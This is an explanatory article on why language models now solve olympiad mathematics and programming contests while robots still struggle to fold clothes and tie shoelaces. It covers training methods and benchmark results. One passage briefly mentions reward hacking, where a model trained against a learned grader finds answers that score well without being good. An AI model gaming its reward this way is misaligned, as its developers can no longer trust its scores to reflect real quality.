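# Why language models solve competition mathematics while robots still struggle with laundry and shoelaces

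## The contrast and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence has advanced much faster in mathematics than in handling everyday objects. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve competition problems that almost no adult can solve, while robots remain slow or unreliable at many chores that a child can do. In July 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that a Chinese company's model had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's strongest secondary-school mathematics students.

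The chipmaker NVIDIA also entered a system that year, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The system received the text of Problem 1 and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, without internet access or outside tools. The contest's official graders gave the proof seven points out of seven.

To tie a bow in a shoelace, a robot with two grippers has to keep hold of a soft cord that changes shape whenever they pull on it. *TouchGuide* (2026), a study of the related job of threading a lace through the eyelets of a shoe, describes failures in which a gripper takes the lace at a bad point, or one gripper lets go before the other has a firm hold and the lace slips away. In *STRING*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split the knotting of a rope into crossing, threading and tightening, and point out that tying a shoelace follows the same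 pattern. Their robot succeeded in half of its attempts, averaged over ten tasks that included the rope knot. An earlier two-armed robot, described in *In-air Knotting of Rope using Dual-Arm Robot based on Deep Learning* (2021), tied a bow in 19 in 20 attempts, but it used a rope in mid-air rather than a lace on a shoe.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but can hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. People are discussing it again because language models began winning olympiad medals at about the same time as videos appeared of robots clumsily doing laundry. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), an essay from the robot software company Physical Intelligence, remarks that language models solve gold-medal problems but "can't write down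 the answer with a pencil". By June 2026 the paradox had also appeared in a web comic, whose joke seems to be that the machines are only pretending to be bad at housework. The linguistics blog Language Log reprinted the comic in *More on Moravec's Paradox* (2026).

### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the words "the angles of a triangle add up to", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a good model gives most of the probability to "180". A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Language models produce proofs, essays and computer code this way.

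Developers set the adjustable numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous collection of books, web pages and code. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0, one half gives about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training changes the numbers to lower the average penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

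Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Moshkov and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of NVIDIA's model on 414,890 examples drawn from 15,818 hard proof problems. Some were complete proofs, some were repairs of failed proofs, and more than half were judgments of whether a given proof is correct.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of worked examples. The same team trained another copy on 9,597 problems that the original model could solve in one to three of four attempts, which excluded problems that were too hard or too easy. The model wrote 16 proofs for each problem, a judge model graded them, and the training made proofs like the higher-graded ones more likely. If all 16 proofs earn the same grade, the model learns nothing from that problem. Much other training on mathematics and code uses a simpler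 judge, an ordinary program that checks whether the final answer matches or the code passes its tests, which gives a checkable reward.

### Robot policies

The counterpart in a robot is the policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Many factory arms run a fixed script, repeating the same path thousands of times. That works for welding a car frame but not for handling a heap of washing, because no two heaps look alike. Researchers therefore train policies from data instead.

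The usual method is imitation learning. As the roboticist Benjie Holson explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a person does the task hundreds of times by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), and engineers train a model to reproduce the person's actions. Increasingly, engineers start with a model that has already been trained on other data. A vision-language-action model is pretrained on text and images, then trained to output movements instead of words. Holson said such a model already has some notion of what a teapot is before anyone shows it how to lift one.

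Robotics and language modeling use the same names, pretraining and fine-tuning, for the two stages of training. For example, Physical Intelligence pretrained a model on many kinds of robot tasks and then fine-tuned it for particular chores, using less than nine hours of new recordings for most of them.

### The two loops

Language models and robots both take input, compute, and produce output in a loop, but very different things happen between one pass and the next.

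A language model takes in the text so far and puts out one token. The only thing that has changed is that the text is one token longer, and the model can read the new text exactly. If a proof runs into a dead end, the system can throw it away and begin again from precisely the same problem. NVIDIA's olympiad system depended on this. Its first round of work on a problem consisted of 384 separate attempts, and only one finished proof ever reached the graders. The failures cost computing time and nothing else. (A model with access to email or to a company's files is another matter, since its output can then change things that are hard to change back.)

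A robot tying a shoelace takes in camera images and the positions of its joints. The policy uses these to compute a short run of movements, often about a second's worth, and the motors carry it out. The lace has moved by then, so the robot looks again and has to continue from the lace's new position, whether or not the movements had the intended effect.

The new pictures are also incomplete, because fingers hide the part of the lace that matters most and an image does not directly show how firmly a gripper is holding on. The scene can also change while the policy computes. One robot model from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, handles this delay with asynchronous execution, in which the robot continues with movements already computed while the model works out the next ones.

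A robot's mistake can make its next movement more likely to be wrong too. For example, a gripper might drop the lace behind the shoe, where no training demonstration ever put it, leaving the policy to act in an unfamiliar situation. Before trying again, the robot or a person must put everything back, so 384 attempts at a bow would mean untying and re-laying the lace up to 384 times.

### What to ask of a robot result

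Most people see robots mainly in videos. Newman (2026) warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid problems, with cuts that hide how slow the robot is. Published figures are better evidence, but a percentage means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

A robot's score depends on what counts as a success. *FabricBench* (2026), a set of cloth-handling tests in simulation, scores each policy twice, once for finishing the task and once with partial credit for the stages it completed. A policy that tied for best at folding a T-shirt finished 36% of its attempts but earned 63.6 points out of 100 with partial credit, and a press release could correctly report either number.

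Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long task. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a robot handled the thread while a surgeon sewed up an artificial wound. It got 23 of 25 stitches right, or 92%, but only three of the five rounds of five stitches went through without a failure. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* steps in a row succeed with probability *p* to the power *n*. For five stitches at 92%, that is about 66%, close to the observed 60%. Five rounds is a tiny sample, though, and both failures fell on the fifth stitch, so the steps may not have been independent. By the same formula, a robot that is right 99% of the time at each step will probably fail at least once in a hundred-step chore.

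Speed is another measure of a robot's performance. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person. They don't regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work for 20 hours a day, or while its owner is out. This seems right for laundry but less so for cooking, where working too slowly can burn the food.

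Human help is easier to miss. A person may be steering the robot from another room, stepping in whenever it gets stuck, or resetting the table between attempts. The surgical trial handled this well by counting a round as a failure if the surgeon had to stop and correct the robot.

The range of objects and places a robot is tested on often matters more than its headline success rate. *RoboHitch* (2026) describes a one-armed robot that tied a hitch knot in 42 of 50 attempts with the nylon rope from its training. It succeeded in four of five attempts against an unfamiliar background and three of five with a thicker rope, but never with a stiffer polypropylene rope. Researchers use "transfer" to mean success on objects, places or tasks outside the training data, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming it without a test.

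A related question is whether the robot trained in the same setting where it was tested. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door with a key. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, and took this as a sign that it had trained on that particular lock. Holson had a similar worry about the company's chores in general. He said the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock.

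*Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French startup Gobano Robotics that folded towels through an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. The company reports a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's output, and says the robot notices and corrects its own mistakes without a minder. These are strong results for reliability, speed and the amount of human help needed, but the robot was built for this one job and handled only white towels, so they are little evidence that it could fold a family's mixed laundry. The article also describes Neo, a home robot that will attempt laundry and many other chores, but under the control of a person in a virtual-reality headset.

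### Running is a different problem

Some robots can already outrun people. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, two robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds, the faster in 9.39 seconds, according to Jonathan Roberts of Queensland University of Technology. The rules announced by the Beijing Municipal Government (2026) made the race fully autonomous, so if they were followed, no one was steering the robots. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that the robots crashed into a padded wall after the sprint.

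None of this is manipulation, which means moving and changing objects by contact. Balancing is hard for a sprinting robot, but the track is flat and firm, and each stride is much like the last. Getting from place to place tolerates even more error. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Cloth and laces add a further difficulty because they are deformable objects, meaning their shape changes as the robot handles them.

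Chores also vary in how hard they are for robots. Holson argued in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that basic laundry folding suits current techniques unusually well, so a robot that can fold a shirt may still be far from able to do housework in general.

### Five explanations for the gap

Researchers offer five main explanations. Several can be true at once, and Physical Intelligence's essay combines the first two.

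- Evolution: people inherit hands and brains that natural selection shaped over a very long time for seeing and grasping, so these skills feel easy although they are hard, while mathematics is recent and feels as hard as it is.
- Data: the internet holds a vast written record of human reasoning, but hardly any record of the movements and forces with which people do physical work.
- Hands and touch: robot hands are less nimble and less durable than human ones, and their tactile sensing, the measurement of contact and force at the fingers, is poor or absent.
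- Feedback: a computer can often score an answer or a program quickly and exactly, whereas a robot's attempt takes real time, needs resetting and is awkward to grade.
- The kind of task: an olympiad problem is short, complete and fully stated, while a chore takes place in a home that nobody has described in advance, so part of the gap may come from the choice of what to compare.

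## How language models came to solve competition mathematics and coding problems

Language models begin learning to solve these problems in pretraining. The training text includes textbooks with worked examples, forum answers, lecture notes and commented programs, so a model that gets better at predicting the next token also gets better at producing the next line of a solution. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code. They credit this material with enabling the model to write plausible solutions, which later training could sort. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model may have learned part of its reasoning from those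 answers.

Written working helps because a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. If a model has to answer 47 × 36 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication before it produces the first digit. If it first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then adds them to get 1,692, each step is easy, and the model can use the earlier results it has written. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought. In 2022 they found that a few worked examples, or even the phrase "Let's think step by step", could get a large model to write one, and that its answers improved.

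Developers also fine-tuned models on good solutions written by people. Guo and colleagues argue that people tend to write down only the finished solution, without the checking and second thoughts that a model also needs to learn. They also argue that a model that only copies human solutions is unlikely to find better ones.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

DeepSeek's researchers therefore tried leaving out the human solutions. They gave the pretrained model problems with known answers and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. They rewarded each attempt if its final answer matched the known one or its code passed the tests. They also rewarded the model for using the required format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

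Their training rule, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its weight in training, known as its advantage, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (If all eight use the correct format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.) The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these weights.

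The rule gives rare successes more weight. If one of the eight attempts is right, its weight is +2.65, but if seven are right, each correct attempt gets +0.38. If all eight earn the same reward, every weight is zero, which is why NVIDIA's team avoided problems that were too easy or too hard.

Two other terms in the rule keep the model from changing too quickly. The first gives no extra credit for raising the probability of a good attempt beyond a set factor in one update. The second penalizes drifting far from a reference copy of the model, which the researchers replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

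This is a crude way to assign credit because every token in an attempt gets the same weight. If a solution happens to reach the right answer despite a bad step, that step becomes more likely along with the good steps. Such errors tend to average out only over a very large number of attempts. DeepSeek's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

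Training with this simple signal raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's. The examination is a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it began to go back over its own work, although the training did not reward this directly. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the derivation again.

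Researchers disagree about how much of this ability was new. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning: It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning* (2026) argues that the pretrained model could already write the good solutions, and that training made it choose them more often. The starting score of 15.6% fits this view, because the rule can reward a right answer only after the model has produced one. DeepSeek's team partly agrees, concluding that pretrained models have a lot of unused potential, which hard problems and a reliable checker can bring out.

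The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a long solution involves many choices. By the formula for chores with many steps, a model that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time gets about one whole solution in 200 right. At 99% per step, it gets about 60% right. Choosing better at each step can therefore produce whole solutions that the model would almost never have written before.

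Other groups soon got similar results with much smaller models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists replications with as few as 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's model. Most of these replications used the same accuracy and format rewards. But several of the small models had a head start because their developers began with models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

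### Choosing among many attempts

Developers can also use more computing power when the model answers a question, for example by having it make several attempts. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, 16 attempts give an 81% chance. This is useful only if someone can pick out the right attempt.

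When the answer is a number, a program can take the most common answer among a model's attempts. This raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the same examination from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting this way works if the wrong attempts give different answers, leaving the correct one as the most common, but not if most attempts share the same mistake.

For programming problems, running the code is a better test. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes how Google used several copies of its Gemini model at once. Each copy proposed a solution, ran tests on it, and then revised its work based on all the copies' attempts so far.

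Neither method works well for proofs. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines, so there is no common answer to vote for, and test cases can't show that an argument has no gaps. One option is to have another language model judge the proofs, but that model can make mistakes too.

### AlphaProof and proofs that a computer can check

The other option is to write proofs in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check them. A Lean proof is usually a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of statements left to prove. Lean rejects any tactic that does not apply, and a small core program called the kernel checks that the finished proof follows the rules of logic.

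*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains the workings of AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to write such proofs. One of AlphaProof's shortest proofs is for a problem from the 2020 olympiad. The problem concerns four positive numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that add up to 1, each no larger than the one before. Each number is raised to the power of itself, and the four results are multiplied. The task is to show that this product, multiplied by *a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*, is less than 1. AlphaProof's proof has two steps. It first uses a standard inequality between weighted means to show that the product of powers is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². It then passes the remaining inequality to one of Lean's automatic solvers, with a few cubes such as (*a* − *b*)³ as hints.

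AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Given the current state of a proof, the network generates possible tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program runs these tactics in Lean and mostly explores the branches that look most promising.

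The next stage, reinforcement learning, needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. The team therefore fine-tuned a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated each problem in several ways, turning about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

Many of these translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, the translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems right on the first try. These errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For example, if the original problem is to show that *n*² + *n* is always even, and the translation has "odd" instead, AlphaProof can practise by disproving the new statement with *n* = 1.

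During training, a scheduling program picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. Lean checked the result, and the team added successful proofs and disproofs to the training data and discarded failed attempts. The scheduler favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof solved only sometimes. It rarely returned to statements that AlphaProof could prove reliably, and never to ones that AlphaProof had disproved. After each failure, it allowed a longer search on the next attempt, up to a limit. Like DeepSeek's rule, this concentrated training on problems at the edge of what the system could do.

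AlphaProof also provides evidence on whether reinforcement learning only selects among abilities a model already has. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of a set of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. If training had only made the model more likely to produce proofs it could already find, a long enough search by an early version should have found them too. But even the longest search covers a tiny fraction of the possible proofs, so this result does not settle the question.

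For the hardest problems, the team kept training AlphaProof after giving it the problem. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trained on these along with the original. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of past non-geometry olympiad problems with 12 hours of search on one of Google's AI chips, and 58.3% with this method, which took an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

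### The record from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's olympiad. They scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The four included the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved.

The conditions were very different from those of the contest, however. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The system solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arranging things.

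A year later, general language models did better without Lean. Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points at the July 2025 olympiad, enough for gold. Both worked without tools (Willison, 2025). They solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, another combinatorics problem. Contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. Five human contestants got full marks, according to AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

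In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, RedNote (also known as Xiaohongshu) and Huawei, earned full marks, according to AFP's report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. RedNote said the contest's official judges had graded its entry. Seven of the 666 human contestants that year also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

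Progress in programming contests was just as fast. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the leading contest for university teams, and its 2025 finals had 12 problems and a five-hour limit. OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the company had not trained any model specifically for the contest. Two models wrote solutions, and one of them chose which to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 of the problems, but the hardest problem took nine submissions. The models could run their own code but had no internet access.

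Gemini solved 10 of the 12 problems under the same time limit, including one that no university team solved. The task in that problem was to send liquid through a network of ducts to fill a set of reservoirs as fast as possible, and there were infinitely many ways to set the ducts. Gemini's solution gave each reservoir a priority, which made the best setting easy to compute, and then searched for the priorities that constrained the flow most. Lin and Cheng say that the organizers confirmed the submitted solutions but did not examine the system that produced them.

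FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a set of much harder problems. Its most difficult part, Tier 4, originally had 48 problems, which Epoch does not publish. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro then solved 13% in a single run, or 17% when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counted problems solved in either of two runs. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 38%. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the test saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

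OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, so its models may have had an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, the reverse of what a leak would produce. This comparison covers few problems and only one model, but it makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the earlier rise.

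In 2026 AI systems also began to settle questions that had been open for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). The best model in a June test called First Proof solved six of ten unseen problems, but Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, judged that the models still fell short of top mathematicians.

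That judgment was soon out of date. By July, mathematicians had used Anthropic's Fable model to find a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In November, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open question about prime numbers, again with the help of AI.

### Why these tasks suited language models

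Proofs and programs are text, which pretraining teaches a model to produce. Even a small change of medium can take a lot of computation. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which is also text, but people have written relatively little of it. Google DeepMind used about 100,000 chip-days to translate problems into Lean, more than the 80,000 it used for the main round of reinforcement learning. A robot's movements are much further from written language than Lean is.

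Computers can also work on thousands of problems at once, and Lean can save the exact state of a half-finished proof and return to it later. At one minute per attempt, a single robot working without a break would need about ten years to match the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

Checking answers is fast and, for many of these tasks, exact. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network, whose scores are inexact, to grade answers to reasoning problems because, over a long training run, a model tends to find responses that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. For general requests, such as writing, DeepSeek had no exact check and used learned scores, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training.

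Slow checks also delayed progress. Tests of larger software projects took so long that the DeepSeek team did little reinforcement learning on them, and DeepSeek-R1 improved little on its predecessor at this kind of work. Models have since become much better at software.

NVIDIA's successful system for olympiad proofs learned from another language model's grades, which could be wrong, so exact checking was not essential there either. But the grading model was given a complete written argument, while a camera image of a shoelace does not show whether the knot will hold. Open-ended work is also harder to score, and language models do worse on it.

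## How robots learn to fold clothes and tie laces, and how well they do it

A language model can explain how to tie a shoelace, but Google DeepMind's *Our latest advances in robot dexterity* (2024) pointed out that putting such a model in a robot would not enable the robot to tie one. Written instructions leave out most of what the robot has to do. For example, a robot told to fold in the sleeves must first find them.

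### Folding a shirt, step by step

The folding tests in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) began with a shirt on a tablecloth. The robot had to unfold it, spread it flat, fold the sleeves and sides inward, bring up the hem, and make the final folds across the shirt.

In a home, the robot must first get the shirt out of a heap. There it may find, for example, a shirt inside out, a sleeve under another garment, or trousers wound around a towel, as the roboticist Wai-keung Fung writes in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026). If the robot pulls on whatever part it can see, other garments may come too.

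Then the robot has to grasp the cloth. Fabric lying flat on a table gives a gripper little to close on. The number of layers the robot should grip also depends on the step. To open out a crumpled shirt, it usually needs to pinch a single layer, because if it pinches two overlapping parts together, pulling won't separate them. To fold a sleeve inward, it needs to grip both the front and back, or one will slide over the other.

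In *ALOE* (2026), a study of a training method, a robot learned to take a T-shirt out of a basket and fold it. It lost points for closing its gripper on nothing, grasping several layers, shaking the shirt repeatedly, starting to fold before the shirt was flat, or flattening the shirt again midway through folding. The last mistake is easy to make because the robot has to judge from the shape of the cloth which steps it has finished, and a half-folded shirt can look like a badly flattened one.

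Flattening a garment can be harder than folding it. The policy in *LaGarNet* (2026) learned entirely in simulation how to flatten clothes. When tested on real clothes, it succeeded in all ten attempts each for dresses and skirts, but in only four of ten for long-sleeved shirts and three of ten for trousers. Sleeves and trouser legs can twist, cross and get caught under the rest of the garment. The policy also sometimes made a nearly flat garment less flat because it mispredicted the effect of its next move.

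Commercial laundries already had machines for folding flat towels. *A 300 tonne challenge for the AI industry*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a laundry that needed a robot for the steps before folding. The robot picks a clean towel from a hopper, shakes it out, flattens it and feeds it into a folding machine.

Finally, the robot has to line up the edges, and an error in one fold carries over into the next. The garment's starting angle can also matter. In *FoldBack* (2026), a robot folded trousers in 80% of attempts when the trousers lay at the same angle as in its training. Its success rate was 73% when the researchers turned them by 5 to 20 degrees, and 60% at 20 to 30 degrees. The robot made only 15 attempts in each of these two ranges, so the last two figures differ by two successes.

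### Tying a bow, step by step

*FACT* (2026), a study of robots that learn from people, describes the steps in tying a shoelace. The robot picks up both laces, crosses and tightens them, forms a loop with one lace, wraps the other around it, pulls that lace through to make a second loop, and tightens the bow. An attempt counts as a success only if the bow has two loops and stays tied after the robot lets go.

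Crossing the laces and pulling them tight makes a half knot, which only friction keeps closed. The robot then has to let go of at least one lace to make the loop, which can let the half knot loosen. People often press a finger on the knot at this point, but a robot with two simple grippers has no spare finger to do this.

The loop is difficult because a bent lace tends to straighten. *RoboHitch* tested this with ropes and attributes its robot's failures with unfamiliar ropes mainly to stiffness, because those ropes sprang back when the robot bent them. The gripper also has to keep the right tension. If it pulls too hard, the loop shrinks or slips out of its grip, but if it lets the lace go slack, the half knot opens.

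To make the second loop, the robot pushes part of the other lace through a small gap, often out of the cameras' view, and grasps it on the far side. One gripper must let go just as the other takes hold.

The last step is to tighten the bow by pulling on its loops, since pulling on the free ends undoes it. Wrapping the second lace the wrong way makes a granny knot, which looks much like a proper bow but comes loose more easily.

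People can also do all this with shoes they have never seen. Tan's 2021 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Stabilizing demonstration trajectories of linear deformable objects for robotic shoe tying*, lists the variety of shoes as one reason roboticists were still very far from solving the problem. Tan's methods made a recorded tying motion work from different starting lace positions more than 95% of the time, but only in simulation.

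### Why cloth and laces are hard to describe

Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, three for each. A robot can use these numbers and the mug's shape to calculate where every point on the mug is, including the handle on the far side.

No such short list exists for a shirt. Cao and colleagues' simulator represents cloth as a mesh of small triangles that can stretch and bend where they meet. A mesh with 1,000 points would have one roughly every two or three centimetres on an adult's T-shirt, which is too coarse to show small wrinkles but still takes 3,000 numbers to record the points' positions. Such a mesh has about 2,000 triangles, and so about 2 million pairs of a point and a triangle. Because cloth can't pass through itself, the simulator must make sure that no point passes through any triangle.

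Describing a lace takes fewer numbers, but tiny differences in its position can determine whether it is knotted. Suppose a camera looks down on a lace in the outline of a simple overhand knot, with three crossings. Either strand can be on top at each crossing, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. Only the two in which the lace alternates over and under are knots. The other six fall open when someone pulls the ends. All eight have the same outline, and changing which strand is on top at a crossing changes the strands' heights by about the thickness of the lace.

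*KnotDLO* (2025) describes a system that tracked a rope as a curve and worked out which strand was on top at each crossing. Even with this information, its one-handed robot tied an overhand knot in only half of its attempts.

A few well-chosen points can be enough to describe a tidy garment. *FoldNet++* (2026) grades simulated T-shirts by checking whether points such as the shoulders and corners are close enough to where they should be, and reports that these grades largely agree with human judgment. This works in simulation because the computer knows where every point is. When a real shirt is in a heap, most of those points are hidden, and *FoldNet++* used human graders for the real folds.

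Cloth and laces also have properties that a picture may not show, such as stiffness and friction, so two laces can look alike but behave differently under the same pull. For these reasons, many current policies map camera images directly to movements without building a full description of the object. They learn from examples which movements tend to work.

### How a policy turns images into movements

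The examples usually come from teleoperation. In Google DeepMind's ALOHA 2 system, a person moves two small arms by hand, and two larger robot arms copy them. The computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the movements the person commanded. It records 50 movements a second, so a 40-second demonstration contains 2,000. Each movement consists of 14 numbers, six for the joints of each arm and one for each gripper.

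Physical Intelligence, for example, combined such recordings with a pretrained model to build π0, the first of its π models, which appeared in 2024. The larger of π0's two parts is a model with about 3 billion parameters that Google had already trained on images and text. It processes the camera images together with an instruction such as "fold the shirt". Physical Intelligence added a smaller network, with about 300 million parameters, which uses the results and the positions of the robot's joints to produce a sequence of 50 movements.

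Some earlier vision-language-action models produced movements one token at a time, as a language model produces text. The smaller network in π0 instead uses a method called flow matching to produce a whole sequence of movements at once. It starts with random numbers and gradually adjusts them until they describe sensible movements.

To train the network, a program takes a recorded run of movements, *m*, and an equally long list of random numbers, *z*. It then picks a random value of *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

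*x* = (1 − *t*)*z* + *tm*

The mixture is pure noise when *t* is 0 and the recorded movement when *t* is 1. The network receives the mixture *x*, the value of *t*, and the information about the scene. It predicts *m* − *z*, the direction from the noise to the movement, and training reduces the squared error of this prediction.

When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to mix in, so the program starts with fresh noise. It uses the network to predict a direction, moves a tenth of the way along it, and does this ten times in all. Suppose the noise for one joint is −2 and the right movement is 10. If the network predicts perfectly, its output is 12 each time, so each step adds 1.2 and the tenth step ends at 10. The large network needs to run only once for each sequence of movements, while the small one runs ten times, which keeps the delay short.

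The noise is useful because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators move a gripper 10 centimetres to the left to get around a shoe, and the other half move it 10 centimetres to the right. A network trained to predict the movement directly by minimising squared error learns the average, which is no sideways movement, and drives the gripper into the shoe. With flow matching, the random starting point leans slightly to one side, and later steps increase the lean until the movement is close to one of the two that people made.

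Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHA Unleashed*, used a related method called diffusion, which also removes noise in steps. Their recordings came from 35 people, who did the tasks differently despite written instructions. The researchers found that policies without diffusion could not do some of the tasks.

Developers also have to choose how many movements the robot makes before it checks its cameras again. Zhao and colleagues' policy planned 50 movements at a time, which took one second, and carried them all out before checking. The policy in *ALOE* also planned 50 movements, but carried out only five before making a new plan. Checking more often helps the robot respond when a lace slips, but requires more computing and can make the robot switch back and forth between two ways of doing the task.

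Demonstrations vary in quality, and a policy that copies them all will copy their mistakes. A later π model receives extra information during training, including how well each recorded attempt went and pictures of intermediate goals. Developers can then train it on both good and poor attempts, and instruct it to perform the task well when the robot is working. The same model enabled one robot to fold laundry, although its training included no examples of that robot doing the task.

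### Napkins and towels

Before 2022, robotic systems folded an average of three to six garments an hour, according to Michigan Public (2022). That year, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology introduced SpeedFolding, which folded 30 to 40 an hour with a 93% success rate.

Robots first achieved commercial results with simple, uniform items. Dyna Robotics, an American startup, had two robot arms take cloth napkins from a stack, fold each one four times and put it in a bin. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, reports that the arms folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and at 60% of human speed. The success rate and speed come from the company's own announcement, which RoboticsTomorrow (2025) published.

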